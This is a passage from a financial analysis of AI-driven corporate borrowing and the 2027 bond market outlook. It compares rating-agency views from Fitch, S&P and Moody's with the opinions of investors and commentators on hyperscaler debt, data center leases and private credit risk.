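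| Bond market volatility | Will rise in 2027 because of AI borrowing | Will "remain a feature" in 2027 | Volatile yields are a stress scenario, not the base case |
| Credit quality | Broadly benign US outlook, with weak borrowers under pressure | Stable default rates, but Oracle downgraded and Meta on negative outlook | Global conditions weaken, in "pockets" |
| Who could lose money | The AI supply chain and wider capital markets | Technology firms, utilities, chipmakers and private credit | Banks, private credit funds and other investors |

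### Will bond markets become more volatile?

S&P published its 2027 outlook on December 4, seventeen days after Fitch's warning. In *2027 is primed for a risk-reward reset*, Gibson (2026) quotes Alexandre Birry, S&P's global head of credit research, as saying, "Volatility will remain a feature in 2027." This is a weaker claim than Fitch's because it would be true even if volatility didn't increase, for example if spreads typically moved by 3 basis points a day in both 2026 and 2027.

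Birry also gave different causes. He expects investors to worry about how soon AI will make money, where yields are heading and whether wars will keep energy expensive. The AI worry he describes is about profits, not the quantity of bonds for sale. S&P does mention AI borrowing, but as one reason long-term yields might stay high if inflation doesn't fall, not as a reason they might become more volatile.

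S&P comes closer to Fitch in *Global Credit Outlook 2027*. It expects credit to stay available at a higher price, but with "windows", or periods when companies can sell bonds on acceptable terms, that may open and close. A company that can borrow in March but not in April faces a volatile market even if its average cost for the year hardly changes. S&P also thinks spreads are so narrow that they could widen while government yields rise, which could make borrowing too expensive for some companies.

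S&P forecasts that global bond issuance will grow by only 2.7% in 2027 and that investors will have enough money to buy the new bonds, including those that fund AI. The hyperscalers could account for most of that growth. 金融界's count of $6.61 trillion by late October suggests about $8 trillion for all of 2026, so growth of 2.7% would be about $215 billion. Goldman's November forecast implies that the hyperscalers will borrow about $160 billion more in 2027 than in 2026. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of debt, but if they are roughly right, a few technology firms will matter more to the bond market even in a year of slow growth.

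Li Chang, a corporate ratings director at S&P, gave Yicai two reasons to think AI bonds were not yet crowding out other borrowers. Global bond issuance by nonfinancial companies was set to grow by 14% in 2026, and by about 7% even without the technology sector. Demand at September's auctions of 10-year and 30-year Treasuries had also been strong relative to the amount on offer. This is good evidence that borrowers could still find lenders, but weaker evidence that prices would stay stable. Buyers may appear only after yields rise enough to attract them, and the 10-year yield reached its highest level in many years within weeks of those auctions.

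Moody's (2026) considered volatile yields in January, when it set out several scenarios that could hurt borrowers. In one, inflation stopped falling in the year that the Federal Reserve changed its leadership, and investors lost confidence that it would come down. In a separate scenario, AI share prices fell. Moody's stressed that none of them was its base case. The autumn's swings in Treasury yields resembled part of the inflation scenario, so 2027 could be volatile for reasons other than AI borrowing.

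### Will credit quality fall?

In August, S&P Global Ratings forecast that the usual five hyperscalers and SpaceX would raise their combined capital expenditure above $1.3 trillion by 2027. It expected free operating cash flow, its version of free cash flow, to be negative at all six in 2026 and 2027, and did not project a recovery until 2029. Eufinger and Sakasai had expected one of the six, Microsoft, to keep its cash flow comfortably above its investment.

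The recovery depends partly on assumptions in S&P's models, which generally have revenues accelerating in 2028 and capital expenditure growing more slowly. S&P has little hard evidence on the returns that would justify these assumptions, because "the big six hyperscalers don't quantify their returns on investment on AI", according to an S&P report quoted by Nangle (2026) in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*. S&P suggested that the returns might be difficult to calculate or that the firms might choose not to share them. Nangle observes that S&P therefore has to assume that the investment succeeds.

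S&P sets a limit for each company's debt and similar commitments relative to EBITDA, and a company that goes above its limit risks a downgrade. According to Nangle, Microsoft's limit is about one year of EBITDA, because an AAA rating leaves little room for debt. Oracle's is 4.5 years, but its next downgrade would be to junk.

A company can break its limit without borrowing more. Suppose a company has $180 billion of obligations and EBITDA of $100 billion, a ratio of 1.8, and its limit is 2. If EBITDA turns out to be $85 billion instead, the ratio rises to about 2.1. S&P's base case assumes EBITDA will grow quickly, so a company's earnings could rise and still fall short of S&P's forecast.

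On S&P's projections, Alphabet is well within its limit, but Amazon is on course to pass its own by 2027 unless its earnings pick up or its capital expenditure slows. Amazon would not automatically lose its AA rating if that happened, since a committee makes the decision and can consider other strengths. Nangle thinks even a fall to a high A rating would not be a disaster.

Meta is also near its limit, and S&P changed its outlook from stable to negative on October 30. S&P expected Meta's capital expenditure to stay high, its free operating cash flow to remain negative and its ability to make money from AI to be limited, Yicai reported. S&P has already downgraded Oracle, a year after giving it a negative outlook in July 2025, according to PPC Land. But a one-notch cut would leave Meta at A+, six notches above junk, whereas Oracle fell to the lowest investment-grade rating.

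S&P had sounded calmer eleven days before it changed Meta's outlook. At a London roundtable on October 19, Mark Habib, its global head for digital infrastructure, said it was "safe to assume" that there was more AI-linked debt than S&P could see. Jones reports that Habib nevertheless saw no major disconnect that would force S&P to change its ratings. AI bonds had sold off in the preceding weeks, but he said S&P's ratings were designed to take a longer-term view. He would reconsider if the spending began to look unsustainable, for example because the firms invested even more or competition cut into their revenue. The outlook change left Meta's rating in place but showed that S&P had become less confident in it.

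Moody's reached a similar view of the hyperscalers using a different method. On November 30 it forecast that the usual five hyperscalers and CoreWeave would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, up from $800 billion in 2026. The six had generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June, according to 宋 (2026), in *穆迪警告：美国六大AI企业2027年支出将突破1万亿美元*. That is $156 billion less than their planned spending for 2026, though the two periods only partly overlap. Their cash flow would have to grow by about 55% to cover $1 trillion of spending, or by about 31% to keep the gap at $156 billion.

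Moody's thinks most hyperscalers can take on the extra debt, and it doesn't expect demand for AI computing to weaken in 2027. An August 27 event was titled *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (2026). Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, a sister business that doesn't set ratings, is more worried. He said AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if interest rates stayed at their autumn levels, or rose, for more than a quarter or two.

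Moody's and S&P differ more in their headlines than in their analysis of borrowers in general. Moody's expects global credit conditions to "weaken" in 2027, according to Business Standard's *Higher financing costs to weaken global credit conditions in 2027* (2026), while S&P expects them to stay supportive. But Moody's expects the major economies to keep growing and the pressure to fall mainly on companies that have heavy debts or must soon refinance. S&P and Fitch also expect higher costs to hurt weaker borrowers most.

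### Who would bear the losses?

Moody's said on November 30 that more of the risk would pass to the banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centers. One reason is that leases have become shorter. Tenants used to sign leases of 10 to 15 years, but some now sign for as little as four, with options to renew, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). Four years of rent usually won't cover the cost of a building and its equipment, so lenders also depend on the tenant renewing or on someone else wanting the site.

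Some tenants therefore promise to compensate the owner if they leave and the building has lost too much value. In an invented example, a data center costs $10 billion. Lenders provide $9 billion and the owners provide $1 billion. The tenant leaves after four years, before the owners have repaid any of the loan, and the building sells for $6 billion.

| | No guarantee | Tenant guarantees a value of $8 billion |
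|---|---|---|
| Tenant pays | nothing | $2 billion |
| Owners lose | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Lenders lose | $3 billion | $1 billion |

The total loss is $4 billion in both cases, but who bears it depends on the contract. So Moody's can be right that risk is passing to lenders even if Habib is right that hyperscalers are effectively guaranteeing some of the same projects.

The agencies disagree about how to count such guarantees. In October 2025, S&P assessed the $27.3 billion that Beignet Investor, a company owned jointly by Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl, borrowed for Meta's data center in Louisiana. S&P did not count Meta's guarantee as part of Meta's debt, because an outside appraisal valued the site well above the guaranteed amount. This is like expecting the building in the example to sell for more than $8 billion.

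Moody's was more sceptical. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), it pointed out that the reported figures depend heavily on companies' judgments about the future. Under US accounting rules, a company counts a lease renewal only when it is "reasonably certain" and a guarantee payment only when it is "probable". David Gonzales of Moody's told IFR that the accounting for Meta's deal did not match the deal's expected economics. Moody's said it was ready to add such obligations to its own measure of a company's debt.

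Moody's has the better argument here, because Meta is most likely to leave when demand for AI computing has fallen, and data centers would probably then be worth much less than today's appraisal. S&P did say it would keep watching the guarantee and could change its treatment. Moody's isn't stricter on every company, since S&P rates Oracle lower and turned negative on Meta.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Moody's had found $662 billion of data center leases that had not started and were therefore missing from the five firms' balance sheets. By the middle of the year, such leases totaled about $1 trillion, part of $2.8 trillion of commitments. (JPMorgan counts differently and gets a total of $4.49 trillion.) Even Moody's leaves most of the $2.8 trillion out of the firms' adjusted debt, which is about $770 billion.

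Losses at private lenders might not show up in bond prices at first. Many of the loans private funds hold rarely trade, and the funds do not continually revalue them at market prices. In January, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported a Moody's warning that such losses might emerge only when investors tried to withdraw their money. Funds could then reach their withdrawal limits and suspend payments, and the assets behind the loans could lose much of their value before withdrawals resumed.

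If more AI lending moves to private funds, the hyperscalers will sell fewer bonds, and measured volatility could fall instead of rising as Fitch forecasts, although the lenders' risk is just as great. Volatility could then jump if investors who can't withdraw money from those funds sell their publicly traded bonds instead.

S&P also thinks that a sharp slowdown in AI investment could hurt utilities, chipmakers and infrastructure investors, as well as private credit. Moody's expects AI itself to hurt some companies, even if the investment continues. Telecompaper's *AI investment boom will increase credit risks beyond technology in 2027* reports that Moody's expects the effects to differ among companies in the same industry. A software company might struggle with its debts if AI works well enough to take its customers.

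### How much do private information and fees matter?

Rating analysts' access to private information should make them better judges of whether a company can repay, but that access has gaps. Habib said S&P might not see a liability if the hyperscaler did not report it and S&P did not rate the transaction. S&P had no estimate of how much debt such arrangements might add.

Private access has not made capital expenditure easy to predict either. The earliest S&P forecast below comes from The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026), Moody's July forecast comes from Webull, and the latest S&P figure comes from EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

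| Agency and date | Companies | Forecast of yearly capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| S&P, first half of 2026 | Usual five | $1 trillion by 2029 |
| Moody's, July | Usual five and CoreWeave | nearly $1 trillion in 2027 |
| S&P, August | Usual five and SpaceX | more than $1.3 trillion by 2027 |
| Moody's, November | Usual five and CoreWeave | more than $1 trillion in 2027 |
| S&P, December | Usual five and SpaceX | more than $1.4 trillion in 2027 |

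SpaceX would have to spend over $300 billion in 2027 to explain the whole increase between S&P's first two forecasts, so S&P must also have raised its forecast for the other five companies. When S&P downgraded Oracle in July, it admitted underestimating how much the company's AI business would need to invest.

The agencies have less of an advantage in judging volatility. An analyst may learn from confidential plans that a company will need $50 billion, but not how investors will react to the bond sale. Traders who watch orders and prices every day may be better judges of that.

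Borrowers pay the agencies, so an agency risks annoying a client when it cuts a rating. Its warnings therefore deserve more weight than its reassurance. S&P's treatment of Meta's guarantee deserves particular caution because IFR reports that Beignet Investor hired S&P to analyse the deal. That doesn't show that the fee affected S&P's opinion, and S&P later took action against both Oracle and Meta despite having a commercial reason not to.

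A general forecast of volatility is different because it changes no client's rating, so an agency risks little by making one. The three agencies study the same few companies, use many of the same accounts and lack the same figures on earnings from AI, so their similar worries are not three independent confirmations.

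## How did investors and commentators respond?

No prominent investor or commentator seems to have responded publicly to Fitch's November 17 warning by name, but many discussed AI borrowing that month. They mostly asked whether the technology firms could repay their debts and whether the bonds paid enough. Most of their views are compatible with Fitch's forecast, since an investor can believe that the firms will repay and that the bonds pay enough, and still expect prices to swing.

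Market moves that week don't show how investors took the warning, because so much else was happening. The Express Tribune's *Former Wall Street regulator warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession* (2026) mentions Anthropic's approaching stock market debut, the midterm elections and the leadership crisis at Nvidia. Xinhua adds technology firms' rising AI spending and hints from Federal Reserve officials that interest rates might have to rise. Shares fell sharply on November 20, three days after the warning, but these other developments could explain the fall even without it.

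### The case that the firms can carry the debt

Matt Brill of Invesco made this argument most fully on November 30. He wrote that EBITDA growth of $323 billion had "nearly matched" the $365 billion increase in the hyperscalers' debts since the end of 2024.

The firms owe the $365 billion in debt once, but they receive the extra $323 billion in EBITDA every year for as long as their earnings hold up, though they can't use all of it to repay debt.

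A better test is to compare total debt with total EBITDA. The table below applies Brill's two increases to an invented starting point of $300 billion of debt and $500 billion of yearly EBITDA. It then adds an assumed $200 billion of borrowing in 2027, the amount by which Brill expects the firms' spending to exceed their cash flow.

| | Debt | Yearly EBITDA | Debt ÷ EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $300 billion | $500 billion | 0.60 |
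| After Brill's increases | $665 billion | $823 billion | 0.81 |
| End of 2027, if EBITDA grows by 30% | $865 billion | $1,070 billion | 0.81 |
| End of 2027, if EBITDA doesn't grow | $865 billion | $823 billion | 1.05 |

In this example, the firms' debt rises relative to their earnings, but from a very low level. The ratio stops rising in 2027 if Brill's growth forecast is right. Even with no growth, the firms would owe only about a year's EBITDA, roughly the limit S&P sets for Microsoft's AAA rating. So Brill's conclusion holds for the group as a whole, but it is much less reassuring about Oracle, which has far more debt relative to its earnings.

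Brill's figures may also be slightly out of date. According to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026), Goldman Sachs had counted $296 billion of hyperscaler borrowing in 2026 by November 5, including $67 billion since late October from Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and others. Without the $67 billion, Goldman's total is $229 billion, the same as Brill's. He probably used a count from before the latest sales, which would also explain why he lists no bonds from Microsoft. If his $365 billion leaves out the same sales, the firms' debts have grown by about $432 billion, or 1.3 years of the extra EBITDA instead of 1.1.

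The difference between Brill's and Goldman's counts hardly changes whether the firms can repay, but it matters more for volatility. Brill's count makes it look as though the firms had almost stopped selling bonds after the summer, while Goldman's rose by about $100 billion between the end of June and early November.

Earlier in 2026, others had argued that the firms were financially sound. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson said that Alphabet and Meta could borrow much more and still have strong balance sheets. In *Big Tech's AI borrowing boom tests US bond market*, he told City AM that "if AI blows up, it will be bad for their equity", but he thought their debt would probably remain very solid. Nathaniel Rosenbaum, a strategist at JPMorgan, called the new bonds "a net positive" for the market's credit quality. When companies rated AA sell more bonds, the market's average rating rises, because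 many other borrowers are rated only A or BBB. But the average can rise while each hyperscaler becomes a little riskier, and a higher average rating doesn't make bond prices steadier.

PIMCO also prefers today's technology firms to the telecom companies that overbuilt fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure is set to grow faster relative to their assets than the telecom companies' did, but it takes up a smaller share of operating cash flow. PIMCO still sees the hyperscalers' finances weakening. It also points out that telecom investors lost money even though internet traffic grew, because the growth took much longer than the companies had assumed.

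None of this contradicts Fitch, because it concerns default and Fitch's warning is about volatility. Brill expects AI bonds to get cheaper as more borrowers compete for money. He is keeping "dry powder", meaning cash in reserve, to buy them later. He thinks their yields could become a "generational opportunity". Invesco's holdings give it a reason to reassure other investors, but it also stands to gain if prices fall before it spends its cash.

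### How much extra yield is enough?

A second group of investors and strategists thinks the firms are sound but wants them to pay more to borrow. Guy LeBas, a strategist at the wealth manager Janney, told Fortune in November 2025 that spreads could reach 95 basis points, up from an investment-grade average of about 85. The US corporate bond market was growing by $600 billion to $800 billion a year, and he thought the hyperscalers could add 20% to that growth.

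The hyperscalers later borrowed far more than the $120 billion to $160 billion his estimate implies. Yet a year after he spoke, the average spread had fallen to the high 70s in basis points. Investors demanded higher yields for the extra supply from the companies creating it. On November 5, AI companies' investment-grade bonds yielded 148 basis points more than Treasuries, compared with 77 for the rest of the market, according to Bank of America figures in MarketWatch.

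Part of that difference of 71 basis points probably reflects longer maturities and weaker borrowers such as Oracle. Even so, an investor in AI bonds earns substantially more, as long as prices hold. Hyperscaler bonds have an average duration of 8.4 according to Hedgeweek, so a small rise in their spread can cancel a year of the extra income:

0.71 ÷ 8.4 ≈ 0.085 percentage points, or about 8.5 basis points

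Alphabet's 10-year spread rose by 12 basis points in one week in July. An investor who will hold the bond for ten years can ignore that week and keep collecting the higher yield, but a fund manager who reports results every quarter may decide that a spread of 71 basis points isn't enough. If Fitch is right about 2027, more managers are likely to decide the same, and the technology firms would have to pay more to borrow because their bonds were more volatile, even if nobody thought they were more likely to default.

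Dominique Toublan, a strategist at Barclays, asked early in 2026 how investors would respond if the hyperscalers needed another $10 billion each quarter, City AM reported. Amazon alone then sold an average of about $27 billion of bonds a quarter. The technology firms' own bonds reacted much as Toublan had feared, but other companies' bonds hardly reacted.

### Fears of a wider break

Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2021 to 2025, is much more pessimistic. He told CNN that AI was "already a bubble" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"*). CNN published the interview on November 16, the day before Fitch's warning, so he can't have been responding to it.

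Gensler pointed to electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s, when investors paid for the infrastructure first and, in his words, "the revenues come later". He argued that at some point the investment levels off and then shrinks. "The only question is if it's a soft recession or something more dramatic," he said.

Gensler also said that circular financing and off-balance-sheet deals in AI financing make it hard to see how much lenders could lose, according to *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. He expects history to show that lenders lent too much, too quickly.

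In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which uses it to buy $10 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. A lender may take those sales as a sign of strong demand and finance another chip factory. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large customer, and the lender's loan is also at risk, even though it never lent to the developer.

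Telecom equipment makers did something similar in the 1990s by lending customers money to buy their equipment. PIMCO warns that such arrangements can keep an investment boom going for a while but can't prove that ordinary customers want the product. The chipmaker's investment will still have been a good one if AI developers earn enough from real customers.

Gensler talks of a bubble, but his view of which companies would fail is closer to Brill's than that suggests. He expects the biggest technology firms to survive, but thinks bankruptcies could occur among the smaller cloud firms that borrow heavily to rent out computing power to AI developers. He compares the coming downturn to the dotcom crash and expects it to be milder than the 2008 financial crisis.

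Gensler's timing also differs from Fitch's. He told CNN that the trouble would start before the presidential election in November 2028. In an interview posted on November 20, he expected "some breakage" in "the next 18 to 30 months", according to Power and Consequences (2026), in *Agents of Tech*. If he means that nothing will break for at least 18 months, the trouble will begin in May 2028 at the earliest, and his forecast does not cover 2027. If he means that something will break by the end of that period, the trouble could begin in 2027. On either reading, calm bond markets in 2027 would count against Fitch's forecast but would not prove Gensler wrong.

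Xinhua reports that Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, has warned about $3 trillion or so of payment commitments that are not on the leading cloud companies' balance sheets. He said these would quickly become real liabilities if money became scarce, and he thinks this could directly reduce the firms' revenue.

Burry is right that the commitments are very large. Contracts set the payment dates, so scarce money wouldn't make most of the commitments fall due sooner. But it would make borrowing for those payments harder, and the firms would be more likely to have to honor their guarantees.

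The link to revenue is also less direct than Burry suggested. The commitments are future costs, so they would reduce cash flow first. Revenue would fall if AI developers that depend on outside money could no longer pay their cloud bills. This is a serious possibility because demand for AI computing comes from so few companies. Scott Galloway, a professor at New York University, has noted that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a growing share of the demand behind the building boom, 财联社 reported. He warned that spending cuts by such developers could hurt chipmakers, data center operators and lenders.

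Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, voiced a similar fear that week. She said the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg" and warned that a setback in AI could threaten financial stability.

In *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, an episode of their podcast, Patterson and Mallaby cite a Bank of America survey in which almost 40% of fund managers named hyperscalers' capital expenditure as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market. This result doesn't show how likely the managers think a panic is. A manager who sees only a 5% chance of one could still name AI as its most likely cause.

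These fears resemble Fitch's own July warning about an AI correction. They are compatible with the November forecast but go beyond it, since bond prices could swing throughout 2027 without a recession or a wave of bankruptcies.

Ed Yardeni of Yardeni Research disagrees with Gensler. He calls the market a "self-correcting bubble", in which investors' worries about high prices stop shares from rising too far, and he thinks the autumn's falls in AI shares may have been ordinary setbacks. He also notes that chipmakers' shares had become cheaper relative to profits than the market as a whole, unlike in 1999 and 2000. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because chipmakers' profits tend to rise and fall sharply, and their shares can look cheap just because investors expect profits to drop. A self-correcting bubble also involves repeated price falls, so even Yardeni's optimistic view allows for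 plenty of volatility.

### How lenders changed their behavior

Besides demanding higher yields, lenders became pickier about what they would finance. Brill says they increasingly prefer completed data centers to unfinished ones, since a half-built site earns no rent and may never open. They also want stronger leases, more collateral and faster amortization, meaning repayment in regular installments over a shorter period.

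Faster repayment matters because AI equipment ages quickly. For example, a data center company might borrow $10 billion against chips that will be useful for five years. If it repays the loan evenly over ten years, it still owes $5 billion when the chips are nearly worthless. Repaying over five years is safer for the lender because nothing is owed by then, but the company has to repay twice as much in each of those years, when it may still be looking for customers.

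PIMCO also favors secured loans. It argues that covenants, which restrict what a borrower may do, matter as much as the spread. These protections reduce what a lender loses in a default, but they do little to stop a bond's price from moving. Secured loans can also leave other investors worse off. When Amazon pledges equipment to one lender, the holders of its unsecured bonds have a weaker claim on it. This hardly matters for a company as strong as Amazon, but it could matter a lot for a heavily indebted one.

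Xinhua, citing Reuters, reports that some banks that used to finance AI projects eagerly have also become more cautious, even when a leading technology firm guarantees the deal. A bank may fully trust Alphabet's guarantee and still not want to lend more against it, because the bank's existing loans already depend on a handful of technology firms.

Other investors have bought credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. The prices of swaps on Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had reached record highs by November. A bank that has lent to a data center project often can't sell the loan easily, so it may buy a swap on the project's tenant instead. The seller of the swap then bears part of the risk, and the bank can keep lending. Some buyers own no debt from these companies and are betting that the price of the swaps will rise.

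A few managers cut back early. Brian Kloss of the fund manager Brandywine Global was selling some of his highest-rated corporate bonds at a profit in early 2026, when spreads were close to historic lows. "There's fear in markets, and everyone's looking for the next shoe to drop," he told City AM. Index funds don't have that choice, and AI companies' share of the investment-grade index rose from 2.73% at the start of 2025 to 5.14% in late October 2026, according to Bank of America.

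Avoiding AI altogether is harder than avoiding the hyperscalers. Utilities, energy companies and manufacturers have also borrowed to supply data centers, so a fund may depend on AI through companies that don't look like technology firms. Analysts at Apollo warned that a seemingly diversified set of bonds increasingly amounts to "a single macro trade on AI".

### The forecast that most challenges Fitch's

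Bank of America's forecast comes closest to contradicting Fitch. According to MarketWatch, the bank expects AI-related borrowing in credit markets to peak at about $685 billion in 2027, 31% more than in 2026. Almost all of the roughly $160 billion increase would come from private credit, so the public bond market would have to absorb about as much AI debt as it did in 2026, and investors would have had a year to get used to it.

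Goldman, by contrast, expects the hyperscalers to borrow $440 billion in 2027, about 50% more than it had counted for 2026 by early November. The two banks count different borrowers and perhaps different kinds of debt, so both could be right, but their forecasts imply very different years for bond investors. Goldman's record is a reason for caution about any such forecast, since it had expected $250 billion for all of 2026 and the firms passed that with almost two months left.

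The midterm elections also made the timing harder to predict. Oliver Chambers, a portfolio manager at Clark Capital, thought borrowing might start 2027 more slowly while investors worked out the political "rules of the road". He expected the firms to build data centers more slowly but not to build fewer overall, which would give their revenues time to catch up. Denny Fish of Janus Henderson also expected construction to continue but considered its pace and locations uncertain.

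A slower start would help the prices of existing AI bonds, but it wouldn't necessarily make them steadier. Goldman expects access to the bond market to be "somewhat uneven across issuers and highly dependent on the market tone". If several firms wait for a good week and then all try to borrow at once, bonds that investors had expected over a few months could arrive in a few days.
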